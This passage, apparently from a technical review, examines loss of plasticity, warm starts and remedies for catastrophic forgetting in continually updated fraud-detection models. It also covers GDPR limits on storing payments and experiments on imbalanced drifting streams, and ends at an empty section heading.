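Repeated updating can also weaken a network's ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) shows this by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, and each test covered only the pair just learned, so forgetting earlier pairs could not affect the score. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, depending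 on the step size.

In a second experiment, they added classes of photographs five at a time until there were 100, and always trained the network on all the data so far. Because more classes make the task harder, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incremental network was better at first, fell behind after 40 classes and finished with 5% lower accuracy.

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. Some units came to output zero for every input, which stops their incoming weights from learning. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units were in this state after 800 tasks. The average weight also grew, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more redundant, so the layer provided fewer distinct features. A penalty on large weights often helped, as did continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues propose,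 which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random values. Adam, a widely used optimiser, made the problem worse.

In a fraud model's score matrix, this problem would look different from forgetting. The scores just after learning would fall below those of a freshly trained model, and regret could stay small because those lower scores would have less room to drop.

It is uncertain how soon a fraud model would reach this point. By the 2,000th photograph task, the network had taken about 6 million gradient steps. A model that makes one pass a day over 330,000 payments, in batches of 1,000, takes about 120,000 steps a year. Dohare and colleagues say the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

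The pace of change also affects how much plasticity a network loses. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, replaced the abrupt task switches in four benchmarks with gradual transitions, either by blending the inputs or labels of successive tasks or by mixing their examples in shifting proportions. The networks then lost much less plasticity. They argue that when a task changes in small steps, the best nearby solution moves only a little each time and gradient descent can follow it, while an abrupt change may leave the weights near a poor solution. Payment data usually changes gradually enough to benefit from this, though it might not during a sudden fraud campaign.

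Slow change does not fully protect a network from losing plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also tested a regression problem in which one input bit flipped at intervals while the rule behind the targets stayed fixed. This is close to a single task under covariate shift, yet the error still rose over 3 million examples. Their network had only five hidden units, too few to represent the rule, so it had to keep readjusting. But larger networks may only postpone the loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, even when the mix of training data stayed constant. The loss began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Linear models seem to avoid the problem. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that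 even deep networks do not lose plasticity if all their layers are linear.

### The warm-start gap

Even a single restart from old weights can do harm. An operator who keeps a window of stored payments might save time by starting each retraining from yesterday's model, which is called a warm start. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) mentions fraud detection among the systems that need constant updating, but tested warm starts on images. It compared a network trained on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it with a network trained on all of it from random weights.

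Both networks fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an 18-layer network trained with Adam scored 74.4% after a warm start and 78.0% without one. The difference for logistic regression was not significant. Because both halves came from the same distribution and the first half stayed in the training set, neither drift nor missing old data can explain the gap. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause the gap, and it widened with each addition when new images arrived 1,000 at a time.

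Ash and Adams narrowed or closed the gap with shrink and perturb, a method that multiplies all weights by a factor below one and adds a little random noise before each round. With a factor of 0.6, the network matched one trained from scratch and took less time. An ordinary penalty on large weights was not enough in their experiments. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that such a penalty removed the gap in most small networks but gave no benefit in the larger VGG-16, where partial resets worked better. Fraud models for tabular data are often small, so the result for small networks may be more relevant.

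Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that a warm-started network can fit new data with the features it already has, without learning better ones. Large weights encourage this because a step of a given size then changes the network relatively little. When they temporarily raised the step size relative to the weights, the network revised its features and generalised better. The increase has to be temporary because large steps prevent the fine adjustments needed for good accuracy. The smaller relative effect of each step may also explain why growing weights accompany loss of plasticity.

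Early data quality may be a concern in fraud detection because undetected frauds leave wrong labels in payment records. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), networks generalised worse after a warm start if their first dataset was smaller or had more wrong labels, even when the later labels were all correct.

It is unclear whether the gap affects a daily incremental update. *Step Out and Seek Around* (2024) notes that most warm-start studies used small datasets and kept access to all the old data. An incremental fraud model trains only on the new chunk, so if it started from random weights each day, it would have only that day's few hundred frauds to learn from. Ash and Adams found that a warm start often helps when the second dataset is small.

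### When an update improves old performance

An update can lower the error on an old pattern only if some error remains. In the two-weight model, suppose the weights are (0.5, 0), so the output for pattern A is 0.5 when it should be 1. A new chunk contains a fraud with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, and the output for it is also 0.5. The smallest weight change that corrects this output gives (0.75, 0.25), which also raises the output for A to 0.75 without a new example of A. Both patterns involve a new device, and the model's output was too low for both, so their gradients pointed in similar directions. Training a fraud model on a new scam could likewise reduce its error on an older one that shares a merchant type or spending rhythm.

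More examples of the same pattern can help too. In Lin and colleagues' formula, two identical tasks without noise always give negative forgetting. If the model has two weights for each example in a chunk, each new chunk halves its expected squared error. Noise reduces this benefit because the model in their theory fits even the errors in the newest labels. If the noise variance is more than about half the variance of the true signal, another chunk of the same task makes the model worse on average. Stopping each update early should reduce that risk.

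The gains measured so far are small. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones by 3 points when each task had 1,500 digit images, but reduced it when each had 2,500. Van de Ven and colleagues describe such improvement as especially hard to achieve with deep networks. A daily chunk with a few hundred frauds has only a few examples of each of many fraud patterns, so training on this week's frauds may well improve a model's detection of last week's, which would appear as negative regret.

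## How the standard remedies for forgetting work

Some remedies for forgetting put old examples, or imitations of them, back into the training data. Others limit how much the model's outputs or weights can change, or confine each update to part of the model. Researchers developed most of these remedies on image benchmarks with separate tasks, and several behave differently on a payment stream.

### Experience replay

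Experience replay trains on stored records alongside new ones. With daily chunks, each update has three steps:

1. Draw a sample of older payments from a buffer.
2. Train the current model on the new chunk and the sample together.
3. Add some of the new payments to the buffer and drop others, to keep its size fixed.

In the two-weight model, one stored example of pattern A is enough to prevent forgetting, because only the weights (1, −1) fit both A and the new pattern B. Small samples can also work in large networks because, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, learning something new usually takes more training than keeping it.

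Deciding what to store is harder. The usual method, reservoir sampling, fills the buffer with the first m records. When the nth record arrives after that, it draws a random whole number from 1 to n, and if the number is m or less, the new record replaces the one in that slot. Every record so far then has the same chance, m/n, of being in the buffer. The drawback, as *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) points out, is that the buffer reproduces the imbalance of the stream.

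At 330,000 payments a day and a fraud rate of 0.2%, a year's stream has about 120 million payments and 240,000 frauds. A buffer of 10,000 would hold about 20 frauds, and probably none from a holiday campaign of 300. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) describes a class-balanced form of reservoir sampling. If half the buffer were reserved for frauds, it would hold about six from that campaign. An operator who wanted more would have to balance by period or fraud type as well. The buffer can also be filled with records whose gradients differ from one another. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), this improved on reservoir sampling by up to 15% on handwritten digits when some tasks had few examples.

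Balancing inflates the model's fraud probabilities. If s is the share of fraud in the training data and π the real share, the corrected odds are

odds = model's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)]

When half the training data is fraudulent, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.2%. Correcting the scores doesn't change the order of the payments, so it matters for alert thresholds but not for Pr@100.

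Replay can fail if the model memorises the few stored frauds, a risk that De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019) mention in *A continual learning survey*. It also relies on old labels remaining valid. Cossu and colleagues note that, after a real drift, conflicts between old and new labels can keep training from converging. But if a late dispute shows that a stored payment was fraudulent, the operator can correct its label before the next replay, which isn't possible with a method that stores only weights.

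Stored records can also serve as a constraint. Gradient episodic memory, the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed along with their score matrix, blocks steps that would raise the loss on stored examples. A cheaper variant called A-GEM compares the new gradient g with a single gradient h from a random sample of the buffer. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

corrected gradient = g − (g·h / |h|²) h

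In the two-weight model at (0.75, −0.25), the corrected step for B changes only the second weight. The error on B shrinks while the output for A stays at 0.75.

### Generative replay

Generative replay replaces the buffer with a model that produces artificial records. In the original version, described in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), each update trains a new generator on a mixture of current inputs and the previous generator's outputs. A new classifier then trains on the current labelled data and on generated inputs labelled by the previous classifier.

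Lebichot and colleagues use a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator turns random numbers into synthetic payments, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in turn learns to produce payments that the discriminator classifies as real. The network is "conditional" because the generator also receives the class and time of the payment it should produce. The operator can therefore generate labelled synthetic frauds from a chosen period.

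Payment tables are hard to imitate because amounts may cluster around several values and some categories are rare. *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals in a single-arm inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) describes CTGAN, a common GAN variant that scales each number relative to its cluster and generates rows conditioned on categories.

The mixing settings give the generator great influence because they make most of the frauds in the update synthetic. Lebichot and colleagues settled on one synthetic old payment for every two new ones, with frauds making up 1% of the synthetic payments. For a day with 330,000 new payments, the update contains about 660 real frauds and 1,650 synthetic ones.

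Errors in the generator therefore pass directly into the classifier. Van de Ven and colleagues say that good generators are hard to train incrementally, and De Lange and colleagues warn of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of record. A generator updated on its own output can also forget. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026), a benchmark covering timing, velocity and multi-account signals, reports the failure stated in its title. Such signals span several payments, so a generator that produces each payment separately could easily lose them even if every row looked realistic.

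*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Tabular Data Classification* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and Díaz-Redondo, 2024) uses a simpler generator that stores prototypes, or representative points. For each new record, the algorithm finds the two nearest prototypes. If the record is far from both or belongs to a new class, it becomes a prototype. Otherwise the algorithm adjusts the existing prototypes. It then mixes the prototypes with new data to train a neural version of a decision forest. The method performed best with 50% synthetic data.

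The algorithm also deletes old, isolated prototypes and points in sparse classes, which helps it follow drift. In a payment stream, the deleted examples could be the rare frauds that replay should preserve.

### Distillation from the previous model

Distillation uses the previous model as a teacher. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) run the old network on the new images and record its output probabilities for the old tasks. They then train the network to minimize the ordinary loss on the new labels plus λ times the difference between its current old-task outputs and the recorded ones.

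"Learning without Forgetting" softens the outputs with a temperature T before comparing them, replacing each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. At T = 2, the value the paper uses, a fraud probability of 2% becomes 12.5%, so small probabilities have more influence on training.

Li and Hoiem gave every task its own output, but a fraud model has only one, and there the two parts of the loss can conflict. If the new label is y, the old model's probability is q and T is 1, the total loss is lowest at

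p = (y + λq) / (1 + λ)

If the old model gives a new kind of fraud a score of 2%, then with λ = 1 the updated model's target is 51% instead of 100%. Distillation on new payments therefore interferes most with learning the frauds that the old model missed.

Distillation on new payments also protects old patterns only where the new payments resemble them. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may sample the old task poorly, and De Lange and colleagues cite evidence that the method is vulnerable when the inputs shift. For example, a quiet week in March contains few payments that would help preserve the model's response to a Christmas fraud. Applying distillation to stored or generated old payments avoids both problems, but the operator then needs a buffer or a generator again.

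### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It keeps no old records. After training on the old data, it saves each weight wᵢ* and an estimate Fᵢ of that weight's importance. Training on new data then minimises

new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. It comes from Bayes' rule. The distribution over weights inferred from the old data becomes the prior for the new training, and EWC approximates that prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights. F is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in each weight.

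In the two-weight model, pattern A depends only on the first weight, so F is (1, 0). The second weight can change without penalty, and EWC reaches (1, −1), which fits both patterns. But if an old pattern depended on the sum of two weights, EWC's diagonal penalty would apply to each weight separately, penalizing even changes that cancel out.

One weight is enough to show what λ does. Suppose the old optimum is 0, the new optimum is 1, and both losses have curvature 1. EWC minimises

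½(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w²

Setting the derivative, (w − 1) + λw, to zero gives w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the weight stops halfway, at 0.50. With λ = 0.01 it reaches 0.99, so the old data have almost no protection.

Lebichot and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 on their validation days. This small value does not prove that their penalty was weak, because the penalty's strength depends on λF and the scale of F varies widely. They also describe F as the inverse of importance, which would protect the wrong weights, but their next sentence gives the correct relation, so this is probably a wording error.

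Their formula also ties each weight to its value after the previous day's chunk, so the anchor moves daily and the penalty can only slow forgetting. In the one-weight example, the remaining distance to the new optimum is multiplied by λ/(1 + λ) each day. Even with λ = 1, the weight reaches 0.99 after a week.

Keeping a separate penalty for every old chunk has the opposite effect. If 60 earlier chunks all had their optimum at 0 and the next had its optimum at 1, the update would reach only 1/(1 + 60λ), or 0.016 with λ = 1. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a compromise that keeps a single running penalty and updates it after each task. Some versions gradually discount older importance values.

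### Why the importance estimates can go wrong

Implementations of EWC compute the Fisher information F in different ways, and the differences are large for a fraud model. In logistic regression, the exact Fisher averages over both possible labels, so a payment with feature value x and fraud score p contributes x²p(1 − p) to the importance of that feature's weight. The more common empirical Fisher uses only the recorded label y, so the same payment contributes x²(p − y)².

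Two recent papers criticise the empirical version because it gives little weight to records that the model already classifies well. Liu and Chang (2026) propose in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* to reverse the sign of the model's raw outputs while computing importance. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) instead divides out the size of each record's output error. With two classes, the factors are as follows:

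| Payment | Fraud score | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Liu and Chang | Wiest, undamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, detected | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Fraud, missed | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Genuine, low score | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1 |

Under the empirical Fisher, a missed fraud counts about ten thousand times as much as a detected one. The penalty therefore mostly protects weights connected with the model's mistakes or with wrong labels, and gives almost no protection to the frauds the model recognises best. The two corrections remove this problem but create another, because each genuine payment then counts about as much as a detected fraud, and there are 500 genuine payments for every fraud. Computing importance separately for each class would probably help, though none of these papers tested payment data.

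Versions of Wiest's method matched or beat ordinary EWC on image, text and forecasting tasks, with a gain of 2.0 percentage points on one image benchmark. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an extreme case of the original problem. After the model had converged, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The remedy was to compute F early in training, while the errors were still large.

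The scale of F also explains why λ does not carry over between studies. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found that the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between implementations. On a five-task photograph benchmark, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% without EWC.

Computing F can take longer than training. EWC took 657 minutes on the Worldline stream, compared with 19 minutes for plain incremental updating. Van de Ven's results suggest a faster way, since computing the exact Fisher on 500 examples gave 84.6% and added little time. But a random sample of 500 payments would contain about one fraud, so an operator would have to sample frauds separately. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the extra computation by reusing squared gradients that some optimisers already record during training.

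### Incremental moment matching

Incremental moment matching (IMM) trains on the new data first and then combines the old and new weights. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) present two versions in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching*. Mean-IMM takes a weighted average of the networks' weights. Mode-IMM also multiplies each network's value for a weight by its Fisher importance:

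w = (α₁F₁w₁ + α₂F₂w₂) / (α₁F₁ + α₂F₂)

If a weight is 0 in the old network and 1 in the new one, and both networks have the same α, mean-IMM sets the merged weight to 0.5. If the weight is three times as important to the old network as to the new one, mode-IMM sets it to 0.25.

Averaging two networks works only if networks with weights between theirs also perform well. Two networks with different random starting weights may compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and their average can be useless. Lee and colleagues therefore start each new network from the previous one's weights, a step they found critical. They can also add a small penalty on the distance between the old and new weights, and Lebichot and colleagues used this version.

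Averaging over a long stream makes the model slow to adapt. Lebichot and colleagues give every daily network the same weight, 1/t after t chunks, so on day 60 the newest network has one sixtieth of the total weight. If fraud changed permanently that day and every later network learned the new pattern at once, those networks would still have only a third of the weight after another 30 days. Giving the newest network a fixed share, or averaging only a limited number of past networks, would keep the average responsive but would let old patterns fade.

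### Frozen layers and diverse ensembles

An operator can also freeze most of a network. Lebichot and colleagues train the whole network on an initial 61 days of data and then update only its last layer. The frozen layers turn each payment into a fixed set of features, and the last layer is in effect a logistic regression on them. This layer can still forget through the same interference that affects any linear model, but a misleading chunk of data cannot damage the features.

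A new kind of fraud may depend on something the frozen layers do not capture. Li and Hoiem observe that fixed features usually do worse on a new task for this reason. Unfreezing the network occasionally would help, but it would expose the features to forgetting again. Other architectural methods give each task its own weights, but most of them need to know which task a record belongs to, and payment records do not include that information.

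Negative correlation learning trains several networks together and averages their outputs. For network m with output F_m, ensemble average F and target t, the error on one record is

½(F_m − t)² + λ(F_m − F) × (sum of the other networks' deviations from F)

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the second term equals −λ(F_m − F)², which rewards a network for differing from the ensemble.

The usual training rule treats F as fixed when computing the gradient of the second term, so each network's error signal is (F_m − t) − λ(F_m − F). With λ = 1, the value Lebichot and colleagues chose, this reduces to F − t, the error of the whole ensemble. Suppose two networks score a fraud at 0.6 and 0.8. Separate training would use errors of 0.4 and 0.2, which would bring the scores closer together. Negative correlation learning uses 0.3 for both, so they stay different.

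None of this protects old patterns directly. One network may happen to retain a pattern that the others have lost, but averaging over ten networks, as in the Worldline study, dilutes its contribution.

### Incremental and boosted trees

A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows from a stream without storing it. Each leaf keeps counts of the feature values and classes that reach it, and the tree splits a leaf once the best feature is clearly better than the second best. The required margin is

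ε = √[R² ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

where n is the number of records in the leaf, R the range of the splitting score and δ the accepted chance of a wrong choice.

Rare classes make this slow. If the score is information gain, R is 1 bit with two classes, but at a fraud rate of 0.2% even a perfect split gains only 0.021 bits. With δ = 10⁻⁷, a common setting, ε falls below that after about 18,600 payments, of which about 37 are frauds. To avoid long waits, implementations usually split anyway once ε drops below a fixed threshold. At a typical threshold of 0.05, that happens after about 3,200 payments, of which only about six are frauds.

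In a Hoeffding tree, new records change only the leaves they reach. If no payment resembles pattern A, the leaf for A doesn't change, which prevents the interference seen in the two-weight model. But early Hoeffding trees handled drift poorly, as Cossu and colleagues note. Later versions monitor the error at each node and replace branches that have become inaccurate. Adaptive random forests combine many such trees, each trained on a differently resampled stream. When a tree's errors suggest drift, the forest starts training a replacement and switches to it if further errors confirm the drift. The switch discards everything the old tree had learned, including patterns that might return.

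Boosted models add trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of those before it. An incremental update keeps the old trees and adds a new one, h, with a step size η:

new score = old score + η h(x)

Adding new trees leaves the old ones unchanged, so deleting the new trees restores the earlier model exactly. Updating a network overwrites its old parameter values, so restoring them requires a saved copy.

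Still, the sum of the trees can forget, because each new tree covers the whole feature space, including regions where it had no data. For example, suppose an old boosted model scores both patterns from the two-weight model, A (1, 0) and B (1, 1), at 1. A new chunk contains B, now labelled genuine, and ordinary genuine payments with features (0, 0), which the model correctly scores at 0. The new tree has to output −1 for B and 0 for the others, and it can do this equally well by splitting on either feature. A split on the identity check leaves A's score at 1, but a split on the new device lowers it to 0 when η is 1.

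The model also grows with every update. Ten new trees a day would add 3,650 a year, and all of them have to run on each payment. Dropping the oldest trees is risky because later trees correct their errors. Removing trees is safer in a random forest, where each tree makes its own prediction.

### Models that adapt through examples

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN needs no training on the operator's data. Its developers train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a very large number of synthetic tables. To score a new payment, the operator supplies it with a set of labelled payments, called the context. The network compares the new payment with the context and outputs a fraud probability in a single pass. Its weights stay fixed, and the operator updates the model by changing the context.

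New data therefore cannot overwrite what the network has learned. A fraud pattern disappears when its examples leave the context and comes back when the operator restores them. Choosing a context raises the same problems as choosing a replay buffer. A random sample contains few frauds, and a balanced sample distorts the probabilities.

Processing the context also takes time and memory, which limits its size, and a payment system has only milliseconds to block a purchase. Caching the processed context or retrieving only similar payments can reduce the work, but retrieval may miss a relevant old fraud. The operator also needs the labelled examples whenever the model runs, not just during updates.

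### Storage limits under the GDPR

The remedies differ in what they keep from one update to the next:

| Method | Kept between updates | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | Buffer of real payments | Training on replayed payments |
| Generative replay | Generator, sometimes the previous classifier | Training the generator |
| Distillation | Previous model | Running it on the new chunk |
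| EWC | Old weights and their importance | Computing the Fisher information |
| Moment matching | Average weights, plus importance in mode-IMM | Little for mean-IMM |
| Frozen layers | The model itself | None |
| Negative correlation | All networks in the ensemble | Training and running each one |
| Hoeffding trees | Counts in the leaves | Little per record |
| Added boosted trees | All earlier trees | Slower scoring over time |
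| Examples at prediction time | Labelled payments | Processing them for each prediction |

The GDPR does not support the general claim by Lebichot and colleagues that experience replay is non-compliant and therefore not feasible in a working fraud system. Article 5(1)(e), the storage limitation principle, allows an organisation to keep identifiable personal data "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. It does not specify a number of days or mention replay. Under Recital 39, the organisation should set time limits for erasure or periodic review.

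Fraud prevention can count as such a purpose. Recital 47 recognises processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. The limits on storage still apply, and Article 5(1)(c) also limits the data to what the purpose requires. The operator must be able to show that it meets both conditions.

The retrained model in the same Worldline study uses 61 days of stored payments. If an operator may lawfully keep those payments for retraining, a replay buffer drawn from the same 61 days doesn't require storing them any longer. Keeping a payment from last December that the operator would otherwise have deleted is harder to justify, because the operator must explain why the model needs it for so long. A small, balanced buffer with a fixed expiry date would be easier to justify than a full archive, but evidence that frozen layers worked equally well would weaken the case for either.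 Under Article 28, a company that processes payments for a bank must also follow the bank's instructions on deletion.

The regulation allows longer storage for research and statistics, subject to safeguards. An operational fraud model is unlikely to qualify as statistics, because Recital 162 excludes results used for decisions about particular people. Under Recital 26, data in which codes replace card numbers are still personal if someone could use additional information to link them to a person.

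Synthetic payments fall outside the regulation only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify a person from them by any means reasonably likely to be used. Generative replay does not guarantee anonymity, since a generator can reproduce unusual training records almost exactly. The prototype method of García-Santaclara and colleagues adds outlying records to its prototype set unchanged, although they describe it as working without stored samples. A customer's unusual payment could therefore remain there after the operator had deleted the original.

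## Controlled experiments on streams that get harder, larger or more imbalanced

On a real payment stream, the fraud rate, the volume and the types of fraud all change together, so it is hard to tell which one lowered a model's score. In artificial streams, researchers can change one at a time. Most of these experiments score a classifier only on incoming records. They show how much harder the current problem has become and how well the classifier adapts, but not whether it would still classify old records correctly. In experiments on task order, researchers also retest the classifier on old tasks, which measures forgetting directly.

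### A stream generator with adjustable difficulty

Brzezinski, Minku and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of data difficulty factors on classification*, generated 385 two-class streams of 200,000 records each, 224 stationary and 161 with a drift. In the easiest stream, the classes are equally common and the "minority" class forms one compact cluster inside the majority class. The drift starts at record 70,000 and ends at record 100,000, leaving half the stream for measuring any recovery.

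They varied four properties, alone and in combination:

- The minority share ranges from 50% down to 1%, either throughout the stream or as the result of a drift. In some streams the two classes swap roles.
- The minority cluster splits into three, five or seven smaller ones, or several clusters move or merge.
- Between 20% and 100% of minority records are borderline, meaning that they lie where the two classes overlap.
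- The same shares of minority records are rare cases, which are tiny groups of about one to three records deep inside the majority region.

A split is like a scam that develops into several variants, and a rare case is like a one-off fraud that resembles ordinary purchases.

Five classifiers learned from one record at a time, with no label delay. The simplest was a single Hoeffding tree. Online bagging uses 15 such trees and trains each tree on each record a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so that the trees differ. Oversampling bagging raises that mean for minority records in proportion to the imbalance, and undersampling bagging lowers it for majority records. The fifth, ESOS-ELM, is an ensemble of small neural networks and the only one of the five with a drift detector.

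The main score was the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, over the latest 1,000 records. The formula does not include the class ratio, and coin-flip guessing scores 0.5. But the score is noisy when the minority class is small. At a 1% share, a window holds about ten minority records, so one more miss lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

### Which changes did the most damage

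Imbalance alone did little harm until it became extreme. Scores were nearly the same for minority shares from 10% to 40%. At 2%, the G-mean of the single tree and of ordinary bagging fell to about 0.1, while oversampling and undersampling bagging still averaged 0.947 and 0.956. At 1%, even oversampling bagging found only 81.5% of the minority records. Card fraud makes up about 0.2% of transactions, a smaller share than any the experiment tested.

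Rare cases hurt performance far more than borderline ones. The table gives the G-mean of oversampling bagging on stationary, balanced streams. The last column is calculated by assuming that the classifier misses every rare case, catches all other minority records and has a specificity of 0.98.

| Share of minority records affected | Borderline | Rare | Rare, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.973 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
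| 40% | 0.969 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| 60% | 0.967 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 80% | 0.964 | 0.535 | 0.443 |

The close match up to 60% suggests that the ensemble missed the rare cases but still recognised the rest. At 80%, it did barely better than random guessing.

Results on the drifting streams fit this reading. When the share of rare cases rose from zero to 40%, the G-mean of oversampling bagging fell from 0.989 to 0.833 by the end of the drift and to 0.771 by the end of the stream. An ensemble that received the same rare cases from the first record averaged 0.766, so there was probably no lost performance to recover, although Brzezinski and colleagues describe the drop as a failure to recover. The problem had become harder for any of these classifiers, so the drop is not evidence of forgetting.

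When one cluster split into five, oversampling bagging fell from 0.989 to 0.919 and ESOS-ELM from 0.963 to 0.750, and all five classifiers recovered only partly. When the class consisted of several clusters from the start, every classifier except ESOS-ELM reached about 0.98. The new problem was therefore learnable, and at least part of the loss came from a lack of plasticity, as classifiers that had already learned the old shape adapted slowly. Moving clusters caused a smaller drop, from about 0.975 to 0.940, followed by a good recovery, and merging clusters did little harm.

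Combining a split with heavy imbalance was much worse than either alone. With a constant minority share of 1%, a split into five took undersampling bagging from 0.978 to 0.519, though it recovered to 0.895 by the end. Oversampling bagging dropped to 0.271. When the stream instead began balanced and fell to 1% during the split, undersampling bagging dropped only from 0.988 to 0.892. By record 70,000 it had received about 35,000 minority records, against 700 in the stream that was always imbalanced. It also received many more examples of the new clusters during the transition, so its earlier training is not the only possible reason for the milder drop.

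The hardest streams combined a 1% minority class, split into five parts, with many rare cases. When 40% of cases were rare from the start, ordinary bagging had an average G-mean of zero. When the same difficulties were introduced by a drift, it averaged 0.679 over the whole stream. Part of this advantage comes from including the easy period in the average. But even a perfect score over the first half of the stream would contribute only 0.5, so the ensemble must have averaged at least about 0.36 in the second half. This is indirect evidence that it retained something from the first half that helped it on data from which it could not have learned the task alone, which fits the way Hoeffding trees keep their old splits.

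Brzezinski and colleagues also tested four real datasets, one of which contained about 50,000 credit-scoring records. The minority class made up 18–23% of these records. That imbalance is mild, yet undersampling bagging, the best of the five methods, reached a G-mean of only 0.549, and ordinary bagging scored 0.013. At most 5% of the minority records were in neighbourhoods made up mostly of their own class.

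### A wider range of classifiers and imbalances

Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022), in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams*, compared 24 algorithms on 515 streams. Using Brzezinski and colleagues' generator, among others, they raised the shares of borderline and rare cases from 0 to 100% and varied the class ratio from 1:1 to 100:1. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier's agreement with the true labels exceeds chance agreement.

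Classifiers rank very differently on the two scores. The table shows averages over stationary streams. The last three rows are an adaptive random forest, a version of it that penalises missed minority records more heavily, and ROSE, an ensemble that keeps a separate window of recent records for each class.

| Classifier | G-mean at 1:1 | G-mean at 100:1 | Kappa at 1:1 | Kappa at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
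| Undersampling bagging | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling bagging | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Cost-sensitive forest | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| ROSE | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

Undersampling bagging appears robust when measured by G-mean but nearly useless when measured by kappa. Most of the fall in its kappa comes from the class ratio, just as precision falls when fraud becomes rarer. A classifier with recall and specificity of 0.87 has a kappa of 0.74 on balanced data but only about 0.10 at 100:1. The low kappa still reflects a real problem, because the classifier raises many false alarms for each minority record it finds. G-mean is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model if a fraud team can check only 100 cards a day.

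Borderline cases did almost no harm in balanced streams but became a serious problem when the minority class was small. At 100:1, oversampling bagging averaged a G-mean of 0.65 on streams with borderline cases and 0.39 on streams with rare ones, down from 0.95 and 0.68 under mild imbalance. The adaptive random forest fell to 0.17 and 0.03. The cost-sensitive forest did best, at 0.88 and 0.81, but its kappa on the rare cases was only 0.14.

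Aguiar and colleagues also varied the class imbalance during the stream. It rose steadily in one pattern and rose then fell back in another. In two more, the minority class became the majority, permanently in one and temporarily in the other. Undersampling bagging had an average G-mean of about 0.91 when the imbalance only rose and 0.88 when the classes swapped roles, compared with about 0.81 and 0.65 for the adaptive random forest. ROSE had the best average rank by kappa. Whether the changes were sudden or gradual made little difference.

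The rise-and-fall pattern could test for forgetting, because the stream returns to its original balance. But an average over the whole stream does not compare the last balanced period with the first.

Moving the boundary between the classes hurt the resampling methods, which correct for class sizes but have no mechanism for replacing outdated rules. At a class ratio of 100:1, undersampling bagging had a G-mean of 0.87 without this drift and 0.64 with it, so a model that handles rare classes well may still handle concept drift badly. The G-mean of oversampling bagging fell from 0.61 to 0.25 at the same ratio, and from 0.94 to 0.79 on balanced streams.

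Overlap may matter more when a model has to tell several rare classes apart. Lipska and Stefanowski (2022), in *The Influence of Multiple Classes on Learning Online Classifiers*, repeated much of the original design with two or three minority classes. With two such classes and 20% borderline records in each, oversampling bagging scored about 0.91 and a single tree 0.86, compared with 0.97 for both in the two-class experiment. The comparison is not exact, because each minority class made up only 10% of the stream, whereas the two-class streams were balanced. A minority share of 1% reduced performance less than it had in the two-class experiment. The results would apply more directly to a bank that predicts the type of fraud than to one that only separates fraud from genuine payments.

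### Extra training on isolated cases

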